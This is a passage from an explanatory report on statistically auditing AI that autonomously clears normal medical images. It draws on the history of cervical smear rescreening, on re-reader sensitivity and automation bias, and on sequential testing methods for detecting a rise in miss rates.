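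Fang, Cheuy and colleagues report that their ensemble's performance differed by sex, age and race, possibly because the training data underrepresented some groups. An audit that chose exams only by ensemble disagreement could therefore find a smaller share of the misses in some groups than in others. Randomly choosing exams to re-read within each group would avoid this, though small groups would take longer to yield enough exams.

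Targeted samples work best for changes that the hospital knows about, such as a new scanner, a software update or a contract with another clinic. An unfamiliar disease may not belong to any group that the service has defined. Until someone recognises it, the service depends on the audit's minimum random sample to include some of its cases.

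## What the rescreening of cervical smears showed about both designs

Laboratories that screen for cervical cancer have had to choose between random and directed re-reading for more than thirty years. In these laboratories, a trained technician called a cytotechnologist searches a glass slide of cells from the cervix (the Pap smear) under a microscope. Most slides are read as negative. If one of them contains abnormal cells, the laboratory will probably not find out unless somebody looks at it again.

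### The 10% rule

In the 1980s, US media reported widely on poor practices in laboratories that read cervical smears. The coverage contributed to the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988, according to the CDC's 1997 report *Regulatory Closure of Cervical Cytology Laboratories*. The regulations that followed require every such laboratory to rescreen some of the smears it has read as negative.

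Under the current US federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, a laboratory must review at least 10% of the cases its staff interpreted as negative. A supervisor or an experienced cytotechnologist must complete the review before the laboratory reports the results. The laboratory selects the cases at random from its total caseload, but it must include patients who have a higher than average probability of developing cervical cancer, based on the available information.

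The rule therefore mixes a random audit with an enriched one, without setting a share for the high-risk patients or weights to correct for them. Without weights, a laboratory can badly misjudge its rate of missed disease. *Cost effectiveness of rescreening cervicovaginal smears* (Raab, 1999) used follow-up data on 16,188 rescreened smears. High-grade dysplasia, a serious precancerous change, was found in 0.40% of women with a history of cervical disease and 0.04% of women without one. Suppose a tenth of a laboratory's negative smears come from women with such a history. The overall rate is then about 0.8 per 1,000. If these women supply half of the rescreened smears, the raw rate in the sample is 2.2 per 1,000, nearly three times the true rate. Under the square-root rule, they would supply about a quarter.

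The choice of slides can change the result far more than that. CDC's *Appendix A. False Negatives and False Negative Rates (FNRs)* lists figures from one state laboratory. Re-readers found abnormal cells in 0.7% of a random sample of negative slides, 1.5% of slides from high-risk patients, and 13.6% of old negative slides from patients later diagnosed with a high-grade lesion or cancer.

US laboratories must also do this last kind of review. Whenever a patient has a high-grade lesion or cancer, the laboratory must look again at all her negative slides from the previous five years that it still has.

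### How AutoPap ranked the slides

A patient's history is a crude guide because it ignores what is on the slide. In the mid-1990s, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved NeoPath's AutoPap 300 QC machine, which examined the slides. After cytotechnologists had screened all the slides as usual, the machine scored and ranked those they had called negative by how likely each was to contain an abnormality. Nuovo, Melnikow and Howell explain in *New Tests for Cervical Cancer Screening* that the algorithm used features such as the shape and optical density of the cells. The machine typically didn't show which cells had raised the score, so the cytotechnologist re-reading the slide had to search all of it again.

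The laboratory could set the machine to select 10%, 15% or 20% of the slides for this second search. According to AHCPR's *Evidence Report/Technology Assessment*, the summary of a 1999 review for a US health research agency, the top 10 to 15% of slides should contain 70 to 80% of those that screeners had missed.

Results on real slides varied more. Among archived abnormal slides, 81% of high-grade lesions scored in the top tenth, compared with 54% of low-grade lesions and 38% of borderline abnormalities. One laboratory rescreened 1,680 negative cases by hand and found 37 misses, 23 of them (62%) in AutoPap's top tenth. With so few misses, the true share could be anywhere from about 45% to 78%. Still, 62% is close to the 60% assumed for the imaginary service, which would need about 6,300 re-reads if its scores worked that well.

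### What each method found

*The human false‐negative rate of rescreening Pap tests* (Renshaw, Lezon and Wilbur, 2001) compared routine rescreening with rescreening directed by AutoPap, using the AutoPap clinical trial of 25,124 slides. Routine rescreening found 11 missed abnormalities, including borderline ones, and AutoPap-directed rescreening found 80. The share of abnormal slides that the laboratories missed fell by less than one percentage point with routine rescreening and by 5.7 points with AutoPap, a reduction of more than a quarter of all the misses.

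Part of the gap may exist because directed rescreening covered more slides. The version of AutoPap that the FDA later approved for first screening picks at least 15% of slides for a second review, while the federal minimum is 10%. If the trial used those shares, directed rescreening covered 50% more slides, but its yield per slide was still nearly five times as high. The gap also arose partly because routine re-readers missed most of the abnormal slides they reviewed, as the next section discusses.

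A laboratory can also target its rescreening without a machine. *Percentages of cervical cytologic diagnoses as a quality assurance method* (1998) describes a laboratory that rescreened every negative slide from clinics where more than 20% of results were abnormal, and 5% of the negatives from other clinics. This gave a "false negative fraction" of 5.9%, compared with 3% when the laboratory rescreened a random 10% of all negatives.

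The design is close to a mixed audit because it still guaranteed a sample of slides from low-risk clinics. The 5.9% is unweighted, so it is not an estimate of the laboratory's overall miss rate.

### The quarter that nobody read

NeoPath then sought approval for AutoPap to screen slides before any person did. An FDA advisory panel rejected this use in September 1996, and the company later submitted data on about 31,500 slides, according to Citeline's *In Brief*. The FDA approved the AutoPap Primary Screening System in 1998.

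The approval statement, which beudamed reproduces, allows the system to identify up to 25% of successfully processed slides as needing no further review. Cytotechnologists screen the rest, and at least 15% of all slides get a second manual review. A laboratory with 40,000 smears a year could file 10,000 without anyone looking at them, while people would read the other 30,000 once and at least 6,000 of those twice. As with ChestLink, the approval restricted which cases qualified, and laboratories were not to use the system on slides they had designated as high risk. The text on PubAnnotation shows that the FDA later extended the approval to a newer type of slide and kept both percentages.

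This was autonomous reporting of normal results, more than twenty years before ChestLink. The 10% rule, as worded, applies only to cases that qualified people interpreted as negative, so it does not cover slides that no person interpreted. For automated devices, the regulation requires laboratories to follow the manufacturer's instructions and any other applicable requirements. Under federal guidance, inspectors ask how a laboratory makes sure that the machine archived the right slides, but a laboratory could answer by describing its procedure, without rescreening any of those slides.

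Like a top-score-only audit, the 15% second review leaves out the slides with the lowest scores, so it doesn't fill the gap either. *Evaluation of Cervical Cytology* (McCrory, Matchar and Bastian, 1999), the full version of the AHCPR review, called for studies of the new system that would verify a random sample of women with negative results, using colposcopy (an examination of the cervix under magnification) or tissue samples.

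This question mostly doesn't arise with later devices. The FDA's *Product Classification* defines the current category for AI in this field as systems that select areas of interest on a digital slide and present them to a human reader.

### Can a 10% sample judge a laboratory?

Critics of the 10% rule argued that it found too few misses to be worth the work. Renshaw and colleagues called routine rescreening "an extremely ineffective method to detect error". Defenders of the rule replied that it was there to monitor quality. A sample that finds too few misses to be worthwhile for that purpose can still be adequate for monitoring quality if it is large enough.

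CDC illustrates the usual measure, the false-negative rate, with an example of 1,000 slides, of which a laboratory identifies 20 as abnormal. Rescreening all of the other 980 finds 5 more, so the laboratory missed 5 of 25 abnormal slides, a false-negative rate (1 minus sensitivity) of 20%. Among the 980 slides the laboratory called negative, the miss rate is 5 in 980, or about 0.5%. CDC suggests that a false-negative rate above 20% may indicate a problem.

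If the laboratory rescreened a random tenth of the 980 slides, it would have a 59% chance of finding none of the 5 missed ones and estimating a false-negative rate of zero. If it found one, it would count it as 10 and estimate a rate of 33%. Finding more would raise the estimate further, so no sample could give a result near the true rate of 20%.

Larger laboratories do better. The following table assumes 5 misses per 1,000 negative slides, counting borderline abnormalities. This is the midpoint of the 3 to 7 that the CDC appendix gives for Krieger and Naryshkin, who drew on a random sample of at least a million slides from one laboratory over 15 years. The false-alarm rate is at most 5%, the same limit used for the imaginary service.

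| Negative slides a year | Rescreened at 10% | Misses expected in the sample | Alarm at | Chance of detecting a doubling within a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 200 | 1 | 4 misses | 14% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 5 | 10 misses | 54% |
| 20,000 | 2,000 | 10 | 16 misses | 84% |
| 50,000 | 5,000 | 25 | 34 misses | 99% |

A large laboratory can therefore use the 10% rule to detect a doubling of its miss rate, but the rule is of little use to a small one. It is also a weak test of individual screeners, although the regulation bases each screener's workload limit partly on a review of 10% of the cases he or she called negative. The laboratory must reassess that limit at least every six months. A cytotechnologist who reads 45 negative slides per working day reads about 10,000 a year, so six months of review would cover 500 of them and detect a doubling of that person's miss rate only 38% of the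 time.

Published rescreening results have the same weakness. In the CDC appendix, Tabbara and Sidawy's random sample of 2,124 slides had a miss rate of 0.2%, or about four misses. The 95% interval runs from 0.05% to 0.48%, so the laboratory could have been excellent or average.

Federal surveys of laboratories used even smaller samples. In the 1990s, the government's contractor rescreened 0.1% of a laboratory's annual volume, with a minimum of 100 specimens. Even if all 100 were negative slides and the laboratory missed 10 per 1,000, twice the rate in the table, 37% of such surveys would find no misses. The surveyors also checked staining, record-keeping and quality control, and these checks didn't depend on rare events.

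Rescreening every slide removes the sampling error, but the result still has to be interpreted. After a federal survey found substantial deficiencies at a Rhode Island hospital's laboratory in 1993, the hospital started a review of almost 30,000 slides. The laboratory had been right in 99.4% of cases, but that figure alone doesn't show whether its misses had increased. CDC says that over 99% of negative smears are generally correct, and a laboratory whose misses had doubled from 3 to 6 per 1,000 could also report 99.4%.

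### The case for keeping the random sample

*Weekly rescreening of 10% of the total cervical Papanicolaou smears* calls such a scheme "worthwhile" based on nine months of results. The laboratory rescreened 3,097 of 31,914 slides, and the two readings disagreed on 29, including seven where the original report was wrong. Seven errors give only a rough rate, between 0.9 and 4.7 per 1,000 slides. If the rest of the caseload was similar, about 65 more errors remained among the slides that nobody rescreened, so the scheme is a poor way to protect patients.

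But according to CDC, only random rescreening can be used to calculate a laboratory's false-negative rate or compare it with another's, while a focused review can identify problem areas, such as a particular member of staff. AutoPap's 80 misses therefore can't provide such a rate by themselves, although a properly weighted enriched audit could. McCrory and colleagues similarly thought the 10% rescreen might have an important role in assessing and maintaining quality, though they reported the criticism that it was costly and did little to improve sensitivity.

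The rule may also keep screeners careful. Federal guidance tells laboratories to make sure that screeners do not know which slides will be chosen, so a supervisor could reread any of them. It is hard to measure how many misses this prevents. PathologyOutlines, a reference site for pathologists, still describes the error rate from the 10% rescreen as an effective way to monitor quality. It says laboratories can use the rate in judging a cytotechnologist's accuracy and as one of the triggers for more targeted checks.

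European guidelines instead prefer rapid rescreening, which the training site Eurocytology describes as more accurate than fully rescreening 10% of slides. A second person looks at each slide for about a minute at low magnification and refers anything suspicious for further review. This gives every slide some chance of correction, including those a machine would score low. Using this method for AI-cleared exams would defeat the purpose of clearing them, because a radiologist would again have to open every one.

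### When a better signal than the score exists

Later data from Massachusetts General Hospital, collected from 2009 to 2014, cover 194,656 specimens from 93,169 patients. A semi-automated system first directed the cytotechnologist to selected fields of each slide. Some negative slides then got a full review immediately. The laboratory chose others for a later full review, as a quality check, based on patient risk and the slide's score quintile (the fifth of the ranking into which it fell).

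The hospital's researchers checked this scheme against about 50,000 tests for human papillomavirus (HPV), the main cause of cervical cancer. Abnormal cells appeared in 40% of patients with the virus and 8% of those without it. Yet the manual reviews went too often to older women without HPV and too rarely to younger women with it. The researchers recommended assigning the later review by HPV status and age.

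They also noticed that the abnormality rate in the later review was about 1.9 percentage points higher for every 10-point increase in a group's share of women with HPV. They suggested tracking this slope as a possible marker of how well the first stage was working, because a steeper slope would mean that the first stage was missing more HPV-related abnormalities.

A good signal for choosing which slides to rescreen can lose its value once laboratories act on it earlier. Many laboratories rescreen negative slides from women with high-risk HPV. Narkcham and Thrall (2021), in *Rescreening of high-risk HPV positive Papanicolaou tests initially screened as negative*, studied 3,618 rescreened smears with follow-up biopsies and concluded that the practice had become low-yield now that tests identify the specific HPV type. An AI's score likewise loses value for an audit once the service has used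 it to decide which exams to clear.

### What carries over to imaging AI

The success of AutoPap's directed rescreening depended on having a person read the slides first and a machine that had played no part in that reading rank them, so the machine could give a high score to something the person had overlooked. In an enriched audit of cleared exams, the score usually comes from the same AI that made the mistake. The 62% of misses found in AutoPap's top tenth is therefore a better guide to how well a second algorithm might rank cleared exams than to how well the clearing AI's own score would. In the Norwegian breast data, where the score that would have cleared the exams also ranked them, the comparable shares were 19% and 41%.

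The deterrent effect of rescreening doesn't carry over to AI. A cytotechnologist may work more carefully because a supervisor could check any slide, but an algorithm processes an exam the same way whether or not a radiologist will re-read it. An algorithm is easier to judge than a person, though. A screener may examine no more than 100 slides a day, and colleagues' results are weak evidence of that screener's accuracy. One version of an AI can clear exams at many hospitals, which can pool their re-reads if they use the same threshold and definition of a miss and have similar patients.

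Cervical laboratories also had more misses to count. At 5 misses per 1,000, they needed about 1,800 rescreened slides to detect a doubling, a fifth of what the imaginary service needs at 1 per 1,000. Much of this difference comes from counting borderline abnormalities as misses. The CDC appendix reports that Colgan and colleagues rescreened 3,477 consecutive slides and found abnormalities in 2.4% of them, but definite lesions in only 0.4%. CDC accepts borderline abnormalities as misses in a laboratory's internal checks but requires a definite lesion when an outside body judges the laboratory. A radiology service could likewise use minor misses as an early warning.

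Two other parts of the US rules would suit radiology. Laboratories finish the 10% review before they report the results, so a miss caught on re-reading never reaches the patient as a normal report. A radiology service could likewise hold the automatic reports on its sampled exams until the re-read is done. It could also copy the five-year look-back by checking a patient's earlier cleared exams whenever a cancer is diagnosed. That would find some misses whatever their score, but only after the delay that the audit is meant to avoid. It also would not provide a miss rate.

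The 10% rate is a poor model because it ignores volume. At that rate, the imaginary service would take about nine months to complete its 9,100 re-reads. Radiologists at a network that cleared a million exams a month would re-read 100,000 every month, about eleven times as many as the same test requires.

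## When the re-reader is wrong

The sample sizes so far assume that a radiologist who re-reads an exam notices every missed finding and never suspects one that isn't there. Suppose that re-readers at the imaginary service overlook a quarter of the misses and wrongly suspect a miss in 1% of the other exams. A random audit then needs about 120,000 re-reads to detect a doubling in missed findings, instead of 9,100. If experts check every suspected miss and discard the false ones, about 12,000 re-reads are enough.

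### The apparent miss rate

Let p be the true miss rate. The re-reader's sensitivity, r, is the share of missed findings that he or she notices. The rate of false suspicion, e, is the share of exams without a missed finding in which the re-reader nevertheless reports one. The share of re-read exams that end up on the list of suspected misses is then

apparent miss rate = r × p + (1 − p) × e

With r at 75% and e at 1%, re-reading a whole baseline month of 10,000 cleared exams would turn up 7 or 8 of the 10 misses and about 100 false suspicions. If the miss rate doubled, re-reading a month would turn up 15 misses and still about 100 false suspicions, so the apparent rate would rise by only 7%, from 10.7 to 11.5 per 1,000. Under the formula for a known baseline, detecting that rise takes about 123,000 re-reads, which is more than a year of cleared exams.

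This problem arose early in cervical screening. *Error Rates in Cervical Cytological Screening Tests* discusses a Manchester hospital that retested a sample of women three months after a negative smear. The paper calls the result an "apparent" false negative rate and says its usefulness depends on how far one can ignore false positives. A service can't ignore false positives when the miss rate is 1 per 1,000.

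It might hope to subtract them instead. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, solve the same equation for the true rate. In the audit's terms, their result is

p = (apparent miss rate − e) / (r − e)

The correction requires values of r and e that hold for the audited exams, and when misses are rare, the value of e must be very precise. In the paper's example, 12 of 225 pregnant women in East Africa (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. Correcting for the test's errors lowers the estimate to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty comes from the test's specificity, which was estimated from only 32 people without HIV.

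The imaginary service would be worse off, because if it measured e on 1,000 exams known to be normal, the standard error of e alone would be about 3 per 1,000, three times the baseline miss rate. The corrected rate can even be negative. If the service assumes e is 1% and its re-readers suspect a miss in only 0.8% of exams, the formula gives −2.7 misses per 1,000.

### What adjudication can and cannot correct

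An easier approach is to remove the false suspicions through adjudication, in which one or more experts read each suspected miss again and decide whether it is real. If they always decide correctly, the second term of the formula disappears and the apparent rate becomes r × p.

The first term does not change, because the experts see only the exams in which the re-reader suspected a miss. At baseline, 12,100 re-reads include about 12 misses. The re-reader notices 9 of them, and those go to the experts along with about 120 false suspicions. The other 3 are among the nearly 12,000 exams that the re-reader called normal, and the experts would have to read about 4,000 of those to find one.

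How much adjudication matters depends on e, and published values for chest radiographs differ by up to a factor of forty. *Can AI substitute the first reader in chest radiograph screening?* reports that first readers made 0.002 false-positive detections per exam in a health-screening programme, where hardly anyone is ill. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists deem AI x-ray reports clinically acceptable* describes a study in which radiologists' reports had a specificity of 93.6% for abnormalities that needed referral, so e was about 6%. *AI-Based CXR First Reading* (Vasilev, Vladzymyrskyy and colleagues, 2023) reports a specificity of 92% in Moscow, so e was 8%. The AI and the radiologist had disagreed on three quarters of the exams checked in the Moscow study, so e may be lower on ordinary exams.

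The table keeps r at 75%.

| Rate of false suspicion (e) | Re-reads needed without adjudication | Re-reads needed with perfect adjudication | Suspected misses to adjudicate at baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 33,000 | 12,100 | 33 |
| 1% | 123,000 | 12,100 | 130 |
| 8% | 1,020,000 | 12,100 | 975 |

Even in the worst case, adjudicating fewer than a thousand exams saves about a million re-reads. But the experts have to be strict. If they confirm every real miss but accept one in 20 false suspicions, the service needs about 17,000 re-reads instead of 12,100 when e is 1%.

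An expert who knows that a colleague suspects a miss may tend to agree, or may want to protect whoever made the original report. In the Danish study of 1,961 patients, the radiologist who graded the missed findings did not know whether the AI or a human had missed them, according to RSNA (2024). In Moscow, at least two experts read each exam without seeing each other's opinions, and a third who saw both settled disagreements. The Moscow experts also read 97 exams on which the AI and the radiologist had agreed, a check that is missing from an audit that adjudicates only suspected misses.

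### How much re-readers overlook

Routine reports give a first idea of r. In the Copenhagen study, Plesner and colleagues compared the radiologists' original reports with the verdict of the three thoracic radiologists. The reports had caught 72.3% of the abnormal radiographs (779 of 1,078), compared with 99.1% for the AI, and 93.5% of the critical ones (558 of 597). By the arithmetic above, a re-reader with 72.3% sensitivity would need about 12,500 re-reads to detect a doubling, and one with 93.5% sensitivity would need about 9,700.

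The lower figure partly reflects reporting style. "Abnormal" included changes that the study classed as unremarkable, and a radiologist may see such a change and not mention it. The later Danish study excluded those changes, and its reports caught 87% of the remaining abnormal radiographs. The reports missed 12.8%, but critical or clinically significant misses amounted to only 4.7%, according to HCPLive's *AI Tool Can Rule Out Unremarkable Pathology on Chest X-Ray*. However, the reports in the study that AuntMinnie describes caught only 59.4% of abnormalities that needed referral.

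None of these figures is quite the r that an audit needs, because they cover all abnormal exams and a re-reader has to catch the ones that the AI missed. An abnormality faint enough for the AI to miss may also be hard for a radiologist to see. RSNA's *AI Accurately Identifies Normal and Abnormal Chest X-Rays* (2023) describes the one critical radiograph that the Copenhagen AI missed, of a 44-year-old man with chest pain and very subtle signs of pneumonia. The radiologist had also reported it as normal, and a CT scan five hours later showed the disease. The Stockholm comparison of head CT software also suggests that AI and radiologists tend to miss the same findings, since the two weaker products missed most of the bleeds that the first radiologist had overlooked.

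Re-readers should find it easier to catch the AI's confident errors, such as an obvious tumour with a near-zero score, but people can miss even obvious things when they are looking for something else. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* describes an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched CT scans for lung nodules. The researchers had inserted a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule into the last scan, and about 83% of the radiologists did not notice it. A re-reader with a short checklist of findings could overlook a tumour in the shoulder blade in the same way.

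The highest miss rates among re-readers come from cervical smears. In the AutoPap trial, Renshaw and colleagues found that routine rescreening missed 73% of the abnormal slides at the borderline level, more than three times the miss rate of the first screening. Rescreening directed by AutoPap missed 34%. For definite low-grade lesions, routine rescreening missed 100% and AutoPap-directed rescreening missed 58.8%, although there were few such slides. They concluded that a laboratory cannot use routine rescreening to calculate the false-negative rate of its first screening.

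Renshaw, Brimo and Auger (2009), in *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology*, explain how re-readers' misses lead laboratories to overestimate their sensitivity. Most US laboratories that measured themselves by rescreening reported sensitivities well above 95%, while large blinded studies put the true figure at around 80%. Suppose a laboratory's screeners find 80 of every 100 abnormal slides, and re-readers with a sensitivity of 30% check all the slides the screeners called normal. The re-readers find 6 of the 20 missed slides. The laboratory then calculates that its screeners caught 80 out of 86, or 93%, and its records contain no evidence of the other 14.

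### Reading for something rare

Rarity may partly explain why the same kind of specialist did so much worse the second time. People are more likely to miss something when it seldom appears. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory experiment in which participants missed 7% of targets when they were present 50% of the time, 16% when they were present 10% of the time, and 30% when they were present 1% of the time.

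In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into an urban hospital's normal screening workflow over nine months, which raised the share of exams showing cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 mammograms in a single session, where half showed cancer, and missed 12%. In that session, at least one reader found each of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and seven of the 15 were found by all six.

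Besides the difference in prevalence, the radiologists in the session knew that they were in a study and that no patient depended on them. The researchers argue that this should have made them less careful, but they could not separate its effect from that of prevalence. Other results are less clear-cut. Mallett, Fanshawe and colleagues (2016), in *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers*, note that in eye-tracking studies of chest radiographs, readers who expected more disease looked for longer but were no more accurate. *Hip fracture or not?* reports that when fractures were rare, experts became more reluctant to call a fracture, while doctors from other specialties became more willing to. A service that uses non-radiologists for re-reading might therefore get a higher e as well as a different r.

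*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) shows how much r and e can change. The study used mammograms from 379 women with cancer and 379 without. The original screening radiologists had caught 61% of the cancers and correctly passed 98% of the women without cancer. When study radiologists read the same images in a list where half the women had cancer, they caught 81% and passed 67%. In the formula's terms, r rose from 61% to 81% and e rose from 2% to 33%.

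Re-readers also see abnormal exams more often in an enriched audit, so r may not be the same as in a random audit. The increase is small, though. At the imaginary service, a random sample contains 1 miss per 1,000 exams, the best enriched sample about 2, and a top-score-only sample 6. Evans and colleagues considered their increase, from 3 to 10 per 1,000, too small to affect the readers. The two values of r may also differ because near-threshold abnormalities may look different from low-score ones. If r is 70% under one design and 80% under the other, switching from the first to the second makes misses appear to rise by 14% even if the true rate is unchanged, so a service that switches should measure a new baseline.

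### Hiding the AI's verdict

A re-reader in an audit of cleared exams also knows that the AI has labeled every one of them normal. *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023) measured how such knowledge can affect reading. Radiologists read 90 chest radiographs, half of them with lung cancer, first without AI and then with results from what they believed were real AI programs. For four of the cancers, the researchers set the supposed AI result to "normal". Without AI, the radiologists missed 2.7% of these. With it, they missed 33.0% when they thought the AI's result would stay in the patient's file, and 26.7% when they thought it would be deleted. They missed 20.7% when they thought the result would stay on file and the program also drew boxes around suspicious areas on the images it labeled abnormal.

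These percentages come from only five radiologists and four images, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. Older and larger experiments found an effect in the same direction. Bernstein and colleagues cite a mammography study of earlier detection software in which readers recognised a set of cancers in 46% of readings without the software, but in only 21% when the software had failed to mark them. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment with 27 radiologists and a simulated AI. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82% to 45% among very experienced readers and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers.

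If r fell in the same proportion as in the chest experiment, from 75% to between 52% and 61%, the imaginary service would need 15,000 to 18,000 re-reads instead of 12,100.

A better remedy is to mix the cleared exams into the ordinary worklist, where the radiologist can't tell which exams the AI has flagged. Hiding the AI's output on the screen is not enough if the exams arrive in a folder marked "cleared". Mixing also solves much of the rarity problem, since about 16% of the exams on the ordinary worklist are abnormal at the imaginary service, compared with 0.1% of the cleared ones. But if the software normally displays its marks on flagged exams, their absence gives the cleared ones away, so the service has to switch the display off for the whole mixed list and lose whatever help it gave. Readers who expect more disease may also raise more false suspicions, which means more adjudication.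 The service also has to hold back the automatic reports, because an exam with a finished report in the file is easy to recognise.

### Measuring the re-reader's sensitivity

Evans and colleagues suggest making their method routine. The service would insert exams with a known abnormality into the re-readers' list and count how many they catch. With about 70 of these exams, it could estimate an r of 75% to within 10 percentage points. Including them among 12,100 re-reads would raise the share of abnormal exams only from 0.1% to 0.7%.

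Seeding is fiddly. Evans and colleagues had to invent names, birth dates and requisition numbers, attach a plausible history to each exam and block the results from becoming official. Finding suitable exams is harder. Abnormal exams that the AI flagged are plentiful, but they are probably too easy, as are misses that earlier re-readers caught. The best seeds are misses that were found some other way, and a service with 10 misses a month will not have many. Seeding also measures r without raising it. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity over double screening.

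Laboratories in Canada and Britain use a method that needs no invented patients. Before the full screening of a slide, a different technician looks at it quickly, for 45 to 90 seconds in the Montreal laboratory that Renshaw, Brimo and Auger studied. The full screener does not know the result. The laboratory estimates the quick look's sensitivity from the share of abnormal slides found in full screening that the quick look also caught. It then divides the number of full-screening misses that the quick look caught by that sensitivity to estimate the total number of misses. Across 51,792 slides, this gave a laboratory sensitivity of 85% to 88%, much closer to the results of the blinded studies than the usual 95%. A radiology service with a mixed worklist could similarly test its radiologists on the exams that the AI flagged. This would probably overstate their sensitivity, because an abnormality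 that the AI can see is likely to be easier for a person to see too.

Double reading raises r. If two re-readers each catch 75% of misses and their oversights are unrelated, together they catch 94%. The service then needs only about 9,700 exams, but that means 19,300 readings, compared with 12,100 if one person reads each exam. Detecting a rise therefore takes fewer readings if the second radiologist reads different exams. Double reading makes more sense for a service that wants to measure the miss rate itself, although both readers are likely to miss subtle findings, which would keep the combined r below 94%.

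Later imaging can reveal misses that no re-reader noticed, as the CT scan did for the man in Copenhagen. But only some patients have a later scan, and they tend to be sicker. CT also shows many things that are invisible on a radiograph, so someone has to go back to the first image and judge whether the finding was visible, which is hard to do fairly because knowing the answer makes it look obvious. Evans and colleagues cite reviews of mammograms taken before a cancer diagnosis in which the share classed as missed ranged from 10% to 35%, depending on whether the reviewers knew about the later cancer. *Reasons for truly negative cytology reports* describes a Polish audit of smears from women who later developed invasive cervical cancer. To reduce this bias, the audit gave its experts 374 suspect slides mixed with 866 randomly chosen ones.

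### Why a steady r is enough to detect a rise

A service may never know its r with any confidence, but it doesn't need to know r to detect a rise in misses. After adjudication, the apparent miss rate is r × p before a doubling and r × 2p after it, so r cancels and the ratio is still 2. If r is low, the service must re-read more exams to detect the change, because it finds fewer misses in each thousand. The objection to rescreening that Renshaw and colleagues raised applies to using it to estimate the true miss rate.

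The baseline has to come from the same kind of re-reading as the audit. Suppose the imaginary service takes its baseline of 1 miss per 1,000 exams from a careful validation study, re-reads 9,100 exams and sets the alarm at 15 misses. If its own re-readers catch only 75% of misses, they will find about 14 when the miss rate doubles, and the audit will raise the alarm 39% of the time. If the service had measured the baseline with those same re-readers, it would have found about 0.75 per 1,000 and could have set the alarm at 12, which would detect a doubling 71% of the time.

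The audit also depends on r staying constant. With 12,100 re-reads and an alarm at 15 misses, if r rises from 75% to 90%, perhaps because the service has started to hide the AI's output, the false-alarm rate rises from under 5% to about 14%. If r falls to 60% when misses double, power drops from 80% to 48%. Testing re-readers with 70 seeded exams before and after any change in staff, software or worklist would give some warning of shifts this large.

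Seeds can't show whether the misses themselves have changed. Suppose there are 10 misses a month, half obvious and half very faint, and re-readers catch nine in ten of the obvious ones and three in ten of the faint ones. They would find 6 of the 10. If a software update then removes the 5 obvious misses and adds 15 very faint ones, the total doubles to 20, but re-readers would still find 6.

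## Auditing month after month

The imaginary service needs about 18 months to complete its fixed sample of 9,100 if its radiologists re-read 500 random cleared exams a month. Few managers would wait that long to look at the results. Checking every month raises too many false alarms unless the method is designed for repeated checks. A service that wants to know whether its miss rate has already doubled can use the sequential probability ratio test. The cumulative sum chart is a better fit if the service expects to keep clearing exams for years and doesn't know when a rise might come.

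### Why monthly tests raise too many false alarms

Suppose the service tests at the end of each month, at the 5% level, whether its total misses so far are too high for the number of exams re-read. It would raise an alarm at 3 misses after one month, 6 after five months and 15 after eighteen. If the miss rate never changes, the probability of at least one false alarm in the 18 tests is about 12%, compared with 4% for a single test at the end.

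*Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) describes the same problem in clinical trials. Of the 40 cancer trials Pocock surveyed, 33 had analysed their results while the trial was still running, and most had no agreed rule for stopping early. For two equally effective treatments, he put the chance of finding a "significant" difference at the 5% level at 19% with 10 tests, 25% with 20 and 53% with 1,000. With unlimited testing, a false alarm is certain. The imaginary service's 12% is lower than his figures partly because misses come in whole numbers, so each monthly test has a false-alarm rate of only 1% to 4%.

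Pocock's remedy is to use a stricter significance level for each test. To keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5%, each test should use a level of about 1% if there are 10 tests, or about 0.75% if there are 20. Investigators must fix the number of tests in advance, which is reasonable for a trial that ends but not for a service that clears exams indefinitely.

### The sequential probability ratio test

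The statistician Abraham Wald devised a test that allows a check after every new result. Each month, the service compares how probable its number of misses would be at the doubled rate and at the baseline rate. With 500 re-reads, it expects 1.0 misses at the doubled rate and 0.5 at baseline. By the Poisson formula, the ratio of the two probabilities for x misses is 2^x × e^(−0.5). Taking logarithms gives the amount to add to a running total:

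monthly change = x × ln 2 − 0.5

A month without a miss lowers the total by 0.5, one miss raises it by 0.19, and two raise it by 0.89. The service continues until the total reaches one of two bounds, which depend on the false-alarm rate α and the power 1 − β:

upper bound = ln((1 − β) / α) = ln(0.80 / 0.05) ≈ 2.77

lower bound = ln(β / (1 − α)) = ln(0.20 / 0.95) ≈ −1.56

At the upper bound it raises the alarm, and at the lower bound it concludes that the rate has not doubled.

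If the rate has doubled, the total rises by an average of 0.193 a month. It ends at 2.77 in 80% of tests and at −1.56 in the other 20%, so the average final total is 1.91. Dividing 1.91 by 0.193 gives about 10 months, or 5,000 re-reads.

This is Wald's approximation, which underestimates the time needed here because it assumes that the total lands exactly on a bound. The total usually overshoots because it is checked monthly and misses are counted in whole numbers. An exact calculation gives an average of 13 months and 6,400 re-reads, with slightly better error rates than planned (3% false alarms and 84% power). Updating the total after every exam would reduce the average to about 11 months. If the rate has not changed, the monthly test takes about 11 months on average to reach a decision.

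So the test usually finishes before the 18 months that the fixed sample takes, but it has no guaranteed end. After the miss rate doubles, about one test in five is still undecided at 18 months. These figures also assume re-readers notice every miss. If they notice 75%, the expected counts fall by a quarter and the audits take about a third longer.

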